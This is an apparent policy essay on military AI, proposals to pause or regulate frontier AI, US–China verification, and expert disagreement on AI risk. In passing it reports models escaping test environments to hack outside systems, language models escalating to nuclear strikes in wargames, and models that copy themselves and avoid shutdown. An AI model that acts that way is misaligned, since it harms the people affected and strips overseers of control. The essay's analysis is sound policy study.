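One objection to Karp's argument is that a company can support the military without accepting every use of its technology. Anthropic had spent 18 months getting security clearance for classified work and objected to two uses, so it doesn't resemble the reluctant companies Karp criticises. Engineers who build a weapon may also know best when it isn't ready. A weaker objection is that Palantir earns money from the policy Karp recommends, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't refute them.

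The comparison with the atomic bomb doesn't clearly favour speed either. The bomb could deter because everyone knew what it did and its owners decided when to use it. Rivals can't easily tell how capable a secret AI system is, so it may frighten them without reliably deterring them. Karp himself, in the 2023 essay, called for barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to electricity grids, defence networks and air traffic control.

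### What speed gains

The benefits of speed are clearest in cyber defence. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in software, so defenders need to find and fix them first. In a 2025 competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Waiting a year for a better system would leave such flaws open in the meantime. A bad patch can break something, but engineers can usually test it first and undo it afterwards. This may be why the National Security Agency wanted Mythos despite the ban. Using a model to search code is also easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fears than using it to help run a battle.

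In intelligence, AI mostly saves labour. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for the targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a huge gain if the targets are right. But Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers in that unit recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The system has probably improved since. The number of targets a system produces is still not enough to judge it by, and Hegseth's memo does ask the AI office to rank projects by "speed and impact".

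Drones offer the strongest evidence that falling behind leads to more deaths. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that software that steers the drone over the last stretch raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Both sides change their methods every few weeks, so a procurement system that takes years would deliver equipment the enemy already knows how to defeat.

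These examples support much of what Hegseth wants. The systems involved are fairly limited. They look for flaws, sort images or steer towards a target, and none of these tasks requires superintelligence.

### Reliability and escalation

Lin's order records that language models can depart from their makers' goals, and that this is more dangerous when the models act with little supervision. The Pentagon usually answers that people stay in charge. According to Fox News, the military confirmed using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions.

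A human decision helps only if the person has the time and information to disagree with the machine. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British jet and a US Navy jet as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to question the system. Twenty people doing the work of 2,000 may face a similar problem, because each has a hundred times as much to check.

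Escalation is harder to study, since nobody can run a real nuclear crisis as an experiment. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few cases a model launched a nuclear weapon. Newer models weren't obviously less likely to escalate. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated crises between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported in 2026 that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games and that no model ever surrendered.

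No lives were at stake in these games, and the models may have been imitating dramatic fiction in their training data. The results also need a human comparison. In another study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis scenario to 214 national security experts and to language models. They largely agreed on general strategy but differed significantly on particular actions.

The experiments don't measure how likely AI is to start a war, but they give commanders a good reason not to let a model choose between escalation and restraint. Some governments seem to agree. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model that usually gives good advice may be the greater danger, because busy officers will learn to trust it before they face a kind of crisis its developers never tested it on.

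### The Super Intelligence Office

The administration has continued to promote speed since the memo. Its August 2026 technology strategy has "key provisions to encourage innovation", according to *What Trump’s tech strategy means for the military* (Tucker, 2026). In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

On 13 November the Pentagon therefore renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, promised to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). But the office's existing programmes and partnerships did not change.

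The new name doesn't mean that the Pentagon has superintelligence or has started a project to build it. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the change marks no technical milestone. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The name could still cause confusion. If Congress considered a limit on superintelligence, opponents could say that the limit would take away the army's supply software, and a budget for "super intelligence" could pay for anything from chatbots to an attempt to build actual superintelligence.

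Vincent also found that the office's redesigned website lists only two leaders, and that spokespeople wouldn't confirm who runs Maven. If the office expects to learn quickly from its mistakes, it should at least say who is responsible for them.

### Whether military need justifies systems nobody can control

An army needs weapons that do what its commanders order. American nuclear planners used to say that a bomb must always work when the president orders its use and never otherwise. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks, although some officers worried the locks would delay the weapons' use in a war. The government accepted the risk of delay because a weapon that might act without orders also endangers its owner.

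A superintelligent system that nobody could control would fail the second half of that test completely. Its builder would gain no military advantage from its abilities, because the system might not use them for the builder. An accelerationist can reply that a rival may build one anyway, but a second uncontrolled system wouldn't protect anyone from the first. Military need is a better argument for superintelligence that obeys, and anyone who makes that argument needs alignment to work.

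The case for quickly adopting limited AI is much stronger than the case for superintelligence, and may weaken it. A country that can protect its networks and stop drone attacks with systems it understands has less reason to risk building superintelligence without understanding it.

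## What safety-first proposals ask for and whether they could work

Safety-first proposals differ mainly in how much they would stop. The table lists the main ones, starting with those that would stop least.

| Proposal | What sets it off | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build protective technology first | Nothing, people can start now | Nobody | Nothing |
| Company safety thresholds | The company's own tests find a dangerous ability | The company | The company decides its safeguards are good enough |
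| Required outside evaluation | A company builds a powerful model | A regulator | The model passes |
| Conditional pause | A warning sign | Governments | Safety work catches up |
| International treaty | A deal between the US and China | Inspectors from both countries | Both agree that it is safe to go on |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nothing, it would start now | Governments | Scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it |

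### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, divides the AI safety community into two camps. One wants to race to superintelligence "safely". Its members think somebody will build it anyway, so their own company or country should get there first. The other doesn't want anyone to race, because its members expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable or to leave most people powerless. Tegmark finds that the racers tend to support voluntary commitments, while their opponents want binding standards like those for medicines.

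Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so it didn't separate the camps. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American laboratories to sign, and none did.

The laboratories' main reason for staying at the frontier is that less careful companies would lead if they stopped. Anthropic has also argued that researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the chief executives are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but wrongly believe that nothing can. He added that they also care about money, and that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity.

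The laboratories are right that one company can't end the race by quitting. But the same reasoning has also led people to start new laboratories, which gave the existing ones more rivals to keep up with. Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with AI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they wanted more attention to safety.

Tegmark's division became harder to apply in July 2026, when 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman has talked to the White House about building such tools so that the government could slow AI down later if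 it had to.

OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for the means to slow down, but the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that neither began a formal pause. Asking without pausing is consistent if they really can't stop alone, but then they should accept limits that apply to everyone.

### Defences, thresholds and outside tests

Vitalik Buterin's proposal would stop the least AI development. In 2023 he called for "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things. He wants to speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as vaccines, air filtering and more secure software. This needs no agreement with China, and it helps against both criminals who use AI and AI that escapes control.

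Good defences have already been useful. In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach days before OpenAI linked it to the tests. But people may not be able to build defences that hold against a system much more capable than they are, and d/acc doesn't stop anyone from building such a system.

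As a fallback, Buterin suggested in 2025 fitting large AI computers with a chip that lets them run only if three international bodies sign off every week. The same signatures would unlock every machine in the world, so nobody could make an exception for a favoured company or army. He thought this could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Computers already in use don't have the chip, so governments would need to require it well before the emergency.

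Company thresholds require more of the laboratories. A company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It tests its models for these abilities and promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, if it finds any. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little while rivals continued. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Intense competition therefore weakens these promises when people would most need them.

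The companies' record in 2026 is another reason not to rely on them alone. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that *The New York Times* found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

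Requiring outside evaluation would take the decision away from the company. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes rules that get stricter as systems get more dangerous. Developers of the most capable systems would have to guarantee that the systems are safe and controllable before building them and again before releasing them. The earlier guarantee matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during testing, before any release. Developers of the riskiest systems would also have to pay for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers weren't careless. That would give them a strong reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a much weaker reason to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

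Evaluation also depends on tests that a model can't recognize as tests. If a regulator demanded proof of safety today, perhaps nobody could supply it for the most capable models. An accelerationist would call such a requirement a ban in disguise. Supporters could fairly reply that nobody should release a dangerous product just because it is hard to test.

### Pauses

The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 letter asking for a pause of at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. If they didn't stop quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

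The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no clear test for ending it. It said that people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable, but not who had to be confident. It also asked that the pause be verifiable, but gave companies no way to check that the others had stopped.

A conditional pause would begin only after a warning sign, such as AI that improves itself faster than people can check the results. This makes agreement easier, because people who think the danger is imaginary can accept a condition they never expect to be met. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, imagines a slowdown that starts after a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to frighten both governments.

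But governments can explain a warning away. Models from three companies reached beyond their test environments in 2026, and the United States responded with a voluntary accord. Anyone who wants a conditional pause should get governments to agree on the condition in advance, in terms specific enough that they can't easily deny later that it has been met.

### A treaty between the United States and China

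*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a national pause isn't enough, because superintelligence would endanger everyone wherever somebody built it. Researchers at Soares's institute have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips, and bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes it easier to cheat on the treaty. People could keep using today's AI. The limits would last until development could continue without the risks.

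The draft treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 probably took about 20 times as many, so the treaty would stop companies from repeating a training run done in 2022. Aguirre's proposed ceiling, 10²⁷, is a thousand times higher.

Another proposal would put inspectors inside the laboratories. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls this "whole-lab inspection". American inspectors would work in Chinese companies and Chinese inspectors in American ones, much as Americans and Russians once counted warheads at each other's bases. This would let governments ban particular activities, such as AI doing AI research on its own, instead of only limiting the size of training runs.

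Whether China would agree depends a lot on the terms. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants some constraints on China's AI and only "modest constraints" on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats the talks like an arms control negotiation. Peter Salib thinks China will refuse any deal that keeps it in second place permanently, so in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) he wants the United States to offer China a mutual deal and threaten to hold it back if it refuses. The threat might work, but it could also persuade China that it needs to race.

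Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can both hold back without first trusting each other, as long as each is confident enough that the other is doing the same, as in the trust dilemma. A treaty therefore depends mostly on what inspectors can check.

### A ban on superintelligence

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton signed it, as did people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement doesn't define superintelligence precisely or specify who would enforce the ban. Tegmark argues that lawyers can work out the definitions once people agree they want a ban, as they have for other crimes.

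Yudkowsky and Soares are much more specific. They want all powerful AI chips kept in places that an international authority can monitor, and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside those places. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods. Countries would still have to be willing to destroy an unmonitored data centre. In Kaste's radio report, Soares says time is running out.

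Aguirre proposes a milder version. He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, but allow systems with only one or two of these. He accepts that humanity might choose to build something stronger later, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

Any of these bans could last a very long time. Experts disagree so widely about the risk that a broad consensus isn't likely soon, and it may be impossible to show that superintelligence is safe without building some of it. People who think the danger is severe will accept a long ban, but its length is the reason people who expect AI to cure ageing object. The public seems closer to the safety-first side, although people who want AI to develop more slowly don't necessarily want a ban. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI is developing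 too fast, and only 8% said too slowly.

### What inspectors could observe

How easily someone could hide a forbidden training run depends on the limit. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. This gives the following times for a secret site to reach each limit:

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
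|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A site with 100,000 chips uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes, so satellites and power records would probably reveal it. A site with 1,000 chips could pass for a small factory, yet it would break the treaty's limit in a month. Aguirre's limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it also allows much more powerful models. Newer chips are several times faster, which makes sites easier to hide under either limit.

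Inspectors would have to count chips to catch the small sites. Only a few companies can make the best ones, so AI Frontiers suggests auditing their production and sales and comparing the totals with the number in known data centres. The count would have to be very accurate, because if the world had ten million chips and the records missed 1% of them, 100,000 would be unaccounted for. Some chips have already gone missing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

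Under AI Frontiers' plan, inspectors inside a known laboratory could read staff messages, work logs and code, watch which jobs use the most computing power, and question employees. Companies already record most of this for their own purposes. To hide a large project, a company would have to keep it out of all these records and get many people to lie consistently.

The plan's awkward answer to worries about trade secrets is that China can steal them anyway. That may be true of many secrets, but theft is slow and incomplete, and the plan would let a rival read everything. Some laboratories also do classified work for the military. Inspectors might also use a company's own AI agents to search its records, which is a weakness if the worry is that those agents can't be trusted. The plan also allows for AI from outside the company, which would be safer.

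Some engineers want to check claims without exposing so much. Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, gives examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* of what a laboratory might have to prove, such as that its chips are only running finished models and not training new ones. A device on the network cable records what goes in and out, and a trusted computer repeats some of the work to see whether the results match.

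Inspectors can detect cheating by checking even a small sample of a laboratory's work. If the laboratory had faked 1% of its recorded work and inspectors repeated 500 randomly chosen pieces, they would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one fake. This assumes that the device recorded everything and that every fake gives a noticeably different result, so a government that wanted to cheat would try to make one of those assumptions false.

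Amodo is testing its system on a single rack of chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries, finds that verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. So AI Frontiers is probably right that human inspectors could start soon, but only if the US and Chinese governments are willing to open their laboratories. Tools that reveal less might make them more willing, but those tools aren't ready.

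### What cheaper algorithms would hide

Even a perfect count of chips would not measure improvements in what people can do with them. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous system would need 1,000 times as much computing power as a treaty allows. A thousandfold reduction takes about ten halvings, so at that rate somebody could build the system within the treaty's limit in less than seven years.

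This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as chips. If a research ban slowed the halving to once every two years, the same limit would last about 20 years. The ban would be hard to enforce, because an idea can fit on a whiteboard, and it would restrict scientists' freedom far more than a limit on hardware. It could still have some effect, since researchers usually need many chips to test an idea on a large model, and inspectors could watch the laboratories that have them. Governments could also keep lowering the chip limit, but then they would have to find smaller and smaller hidden sites. A treaty based on chips is therefore better at delaying superintelligence for years than at preventing it forever.

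### A sudden jump when a pause ends

Bostrom warned that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause. If the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold each year, and companies kept building data centres through a three-year pause, they could start a run 64 times larger as soon as the pause ended. Society would then face three years of progress at once, which might be worse than not pausing.

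One way to avoid this is to limit the data centres as well. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Governments could also raise the limit on training gradually. If the limit doubled every year, the 64-fold increase would take six years, with time to study each step. Investors would probably build fewer data centres during a long pause anyway, because they couldn't use them for the most valuable training.

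None of this works if a pause collapses unexpectedly, so anyone who proposes one should be able to explain how it would end as well as how it would start.

### Who would control the controllers

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future run by a few companies and governments. This is a serious objection to most safety-first proposals, because they require somebody to decide who may train powerful AI. A government could use that power to favour its friends, or exempt its own military and end up with the only superintelligence.

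Rules can also protect large companies from small ones, which would benefit the people Andreessen calls "Bootleggers". If a required audit cost $5 million, Anthropic could pay for it with about 40 minutes' revenue, while a start-up with ten employees might have to close. Rules that apply only to training runs above a high level of computing power largely avoid this problem, since start-ups that small can't afford such runs.

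Aguirre replies that racing concentrates power too. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and if those models did most of the world's work, the companies would control most of the economy. Zuckerberg's plan doesn't really change that, because people who use a superintelligent assistant from Meta don't control how Meta trains it. Publishing the weights would spread control much further, but it would also give control to anyone who wanted help with a biological weapon.

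The design of the rules matters more than whether there are any. Buterin's weekly signatures would make it hard to grant secret exemptions, and inspections by a rival country would make it harder to hide a military project. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* expresses doubt that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. It recommends acting only against activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoiding any new regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight chips does badly by these standards, since it would require some way of finding out whether people keep more than that in their garages. They would reply that extinction is worse, which is true, but that argument persuades only people who already think extinction is likely.

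### The benefits people would give up

If superintelligence would save lives, delaying it means more people die, and the break-even calculations show that these deaths can outweigh a small reduction in risk. Aguirre answers that people can get most of the benefits from what he calls Tool AI. This includes specialised systems, like those that predict protein shapes, and general ones that leave the decisions to people, such as an assistant that helps a doctor with any illness.

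This would preserve many of AI's benefits, and the treaty draft also doesn't restrict existing AI. But nobody knows how much slower medicine would advance with tools than with superintelligence. The boundary between tools and agents is also hard to maintain, because programmers can turn a general model into an agent by running it in a loop with access to other software. Developers will want to do this, since an assistant that finishes the job sells better than one that keeps asking the user what to do. Tool AI would need rules on how people use models as well as how they train them.

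### What governments have adopted

By December 2026 the United States had moved towards outside evaluation, but had made almost none of it compulsory. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on advanced AI because he thought it might endanger the country's lead over China, according to Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that the order forbids agencies to require a licence or advance approval. The government therefore can't use the order to stop a release, even if it finds a danger.

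On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chip designer Nvidia and five companies that develop AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all of it. Mascellino points out that the accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

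The accord improves on company thresholds because outsiders would review the controls. But each company can still ignore the auditor's findings, and nothing in the accord would slow development. Two weeks earlier, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made commitments that Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discussed as a proposed slowdown. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The executive order he signed the same day as the accord only changes what federal agencies call AI (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026)).

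Congress considered stronger measures. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A draft from Senate negotiators would go further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

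The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). California and the European Union do have binding rules, though neither law bans superintelligence. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union requires makers of the most powerful general models to test them and reduce serious risks.

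Outside government, a campaign called Team Human began demanding an international agreement to slow AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The United States and China have taken small steps in that direction. After a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The think tank IFP recommends using such talks to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI before anyone has agreed to any.

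On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Four days before the meeting was announced, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that rapidly improving AI could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article doesn't call for slowing down and may not mark a change of policy. China's official record of the meeting gives few details of the guardrails.

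## How much of the disagreement is about facts and how much about values

New evidence could settle some, but not all, of the arguments about guardrails for AI. The two sides make different predictions about how capable AI will become, how soon, and whether anyone can control it. They also disagree about values, including whose interests count, how much risk is acceptable and what progress is for. And they disagree about whether to trust companies, governments or markets with power.

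Resolving any one of these differences would still leave plenty to argue about. If Richard Sutton and Dan Hendrycks both predicted that AI would peacefully replace humanity, Sutton would probably welcome it and Hendrycks would want to prevent it. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI poses that risk. Even if Eliezer Yudkowsky trusted Dario Amodei completely, he would still want Anthropic to stop, because he doesn't think good intentions would make superintelligence safe.

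People who share a worry can also disagree about whom to trust. Mark Zuckerberg and Anthony Aguirre both fear that a few people will control AI, but Zuckerberg would rely on companies like his to give everyone access, while Aguirre would rely on public rules.

### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show whose guests include many AI researchers. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value.

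The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, which gave 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions. In each pair they looked for "root" disagreements, those that don't follow from another disagreement. LeCun, for example, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after extinction. Their root disagreements are about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that nobody survives.

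| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about what will happen or what causes what, only a ninth are about values, and the rest are about definitions. The debate about jobs is similar, and nearly half of the disagreements in it are about forecasts. Values seem to matter more in the debate about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a real relationship, but that sample is too small to be sure.

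The models could have missed values that guests took for granted. Koçak and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the models fill in unstated premises, and 42.5% of the value premises the models found were unstated. Two human reviewers also checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Their check did not cover the later comparison of arguments.

Even so, the one-ninth figure probably understates how much values matter to the dispute about speed. A conclusion like "these risks are manageable" is a prediction, so people who dispute it will mostly argue about predictions. But whether to build superintelligence next year also depends on values, because two guests who both call extinction unacceptable may disagree about whether to accept a 2% chance of it. The method also has no category for trust, so if one guest expects companies to share the benefits of AI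 and another expects them to hoard them, the models would probably record a disagreement about forecasts or causes.

### Two months of argument between sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether the two sides make different predictions only because they haven't listened to each other. For their study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They also recruited 11 people worried about AI, on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and of other effective altruists.

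For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worrier spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
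| Chance that AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of a severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Hardly anyone moved towards the other side because of the discussion. Six of the worriers lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

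The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If so, the sceptics would become more worried, and if not, the worriers would become less worried. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects and most forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do explained little of the gap.

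The groups mostly disagreed about what would happen later: how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worriers started from the fact that large animals died out on most continents after humans arrived, which is evidence for the dominant species argument. The worriers also put more weight on arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

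These are still mostly disagreements about predictions, but data from the next few years won't resolve them easily. The size of the gap also depends on a narrow definition of existential catastrophe, which covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. A world in which people lived comfortably but had no power wouldn't count. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

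People whose predictions differ widely can also favour similar policies. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25% chance.

Past accuracy doesn't show which group is right about catastrophe. The sceptics came from a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with what happened. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and the tournament's subject experts had given 8.6%. That counts against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve. But across all the questions with known answers, people who predicted better were neither more nor less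 worried about long-term risks.

### What AI researchers expect

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) conducted the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. In one question, they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16% because a minority gave much higher figures.

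People worried about AI might have been more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that the result came from people who were already worried. The 5% forecast may still be inaccurate, and the answers are three years old, from before AI agents could do a day's programming.

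The wording also affected the answers. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that people's *inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome. Since this is only one way AI could cause it, their median answer should have been no higher, but it was 10%. Mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. So a difference between 5% and 10% in two surveys may mean very little.

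Who is asked can matter much more. Before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the risk between 40% and 60% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The question was adapted from the researchers' survey, but the audience had chosen to attend and had to pick from ranges instead of giving their own number.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked at the beliefs behind such estimates. He invited 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, thought the risks were overstated and wanted AGI sooner. Those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and wanted more caution.

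The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, Russell's reason for expecting machines to seek power, or knew only the name. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. It might, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Two months of reading and debate also hardly changed the superforecasters' minds.

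### People who agree on the predictions

Values become more important when people have to decide how fast AI should advance. Grace's survey asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

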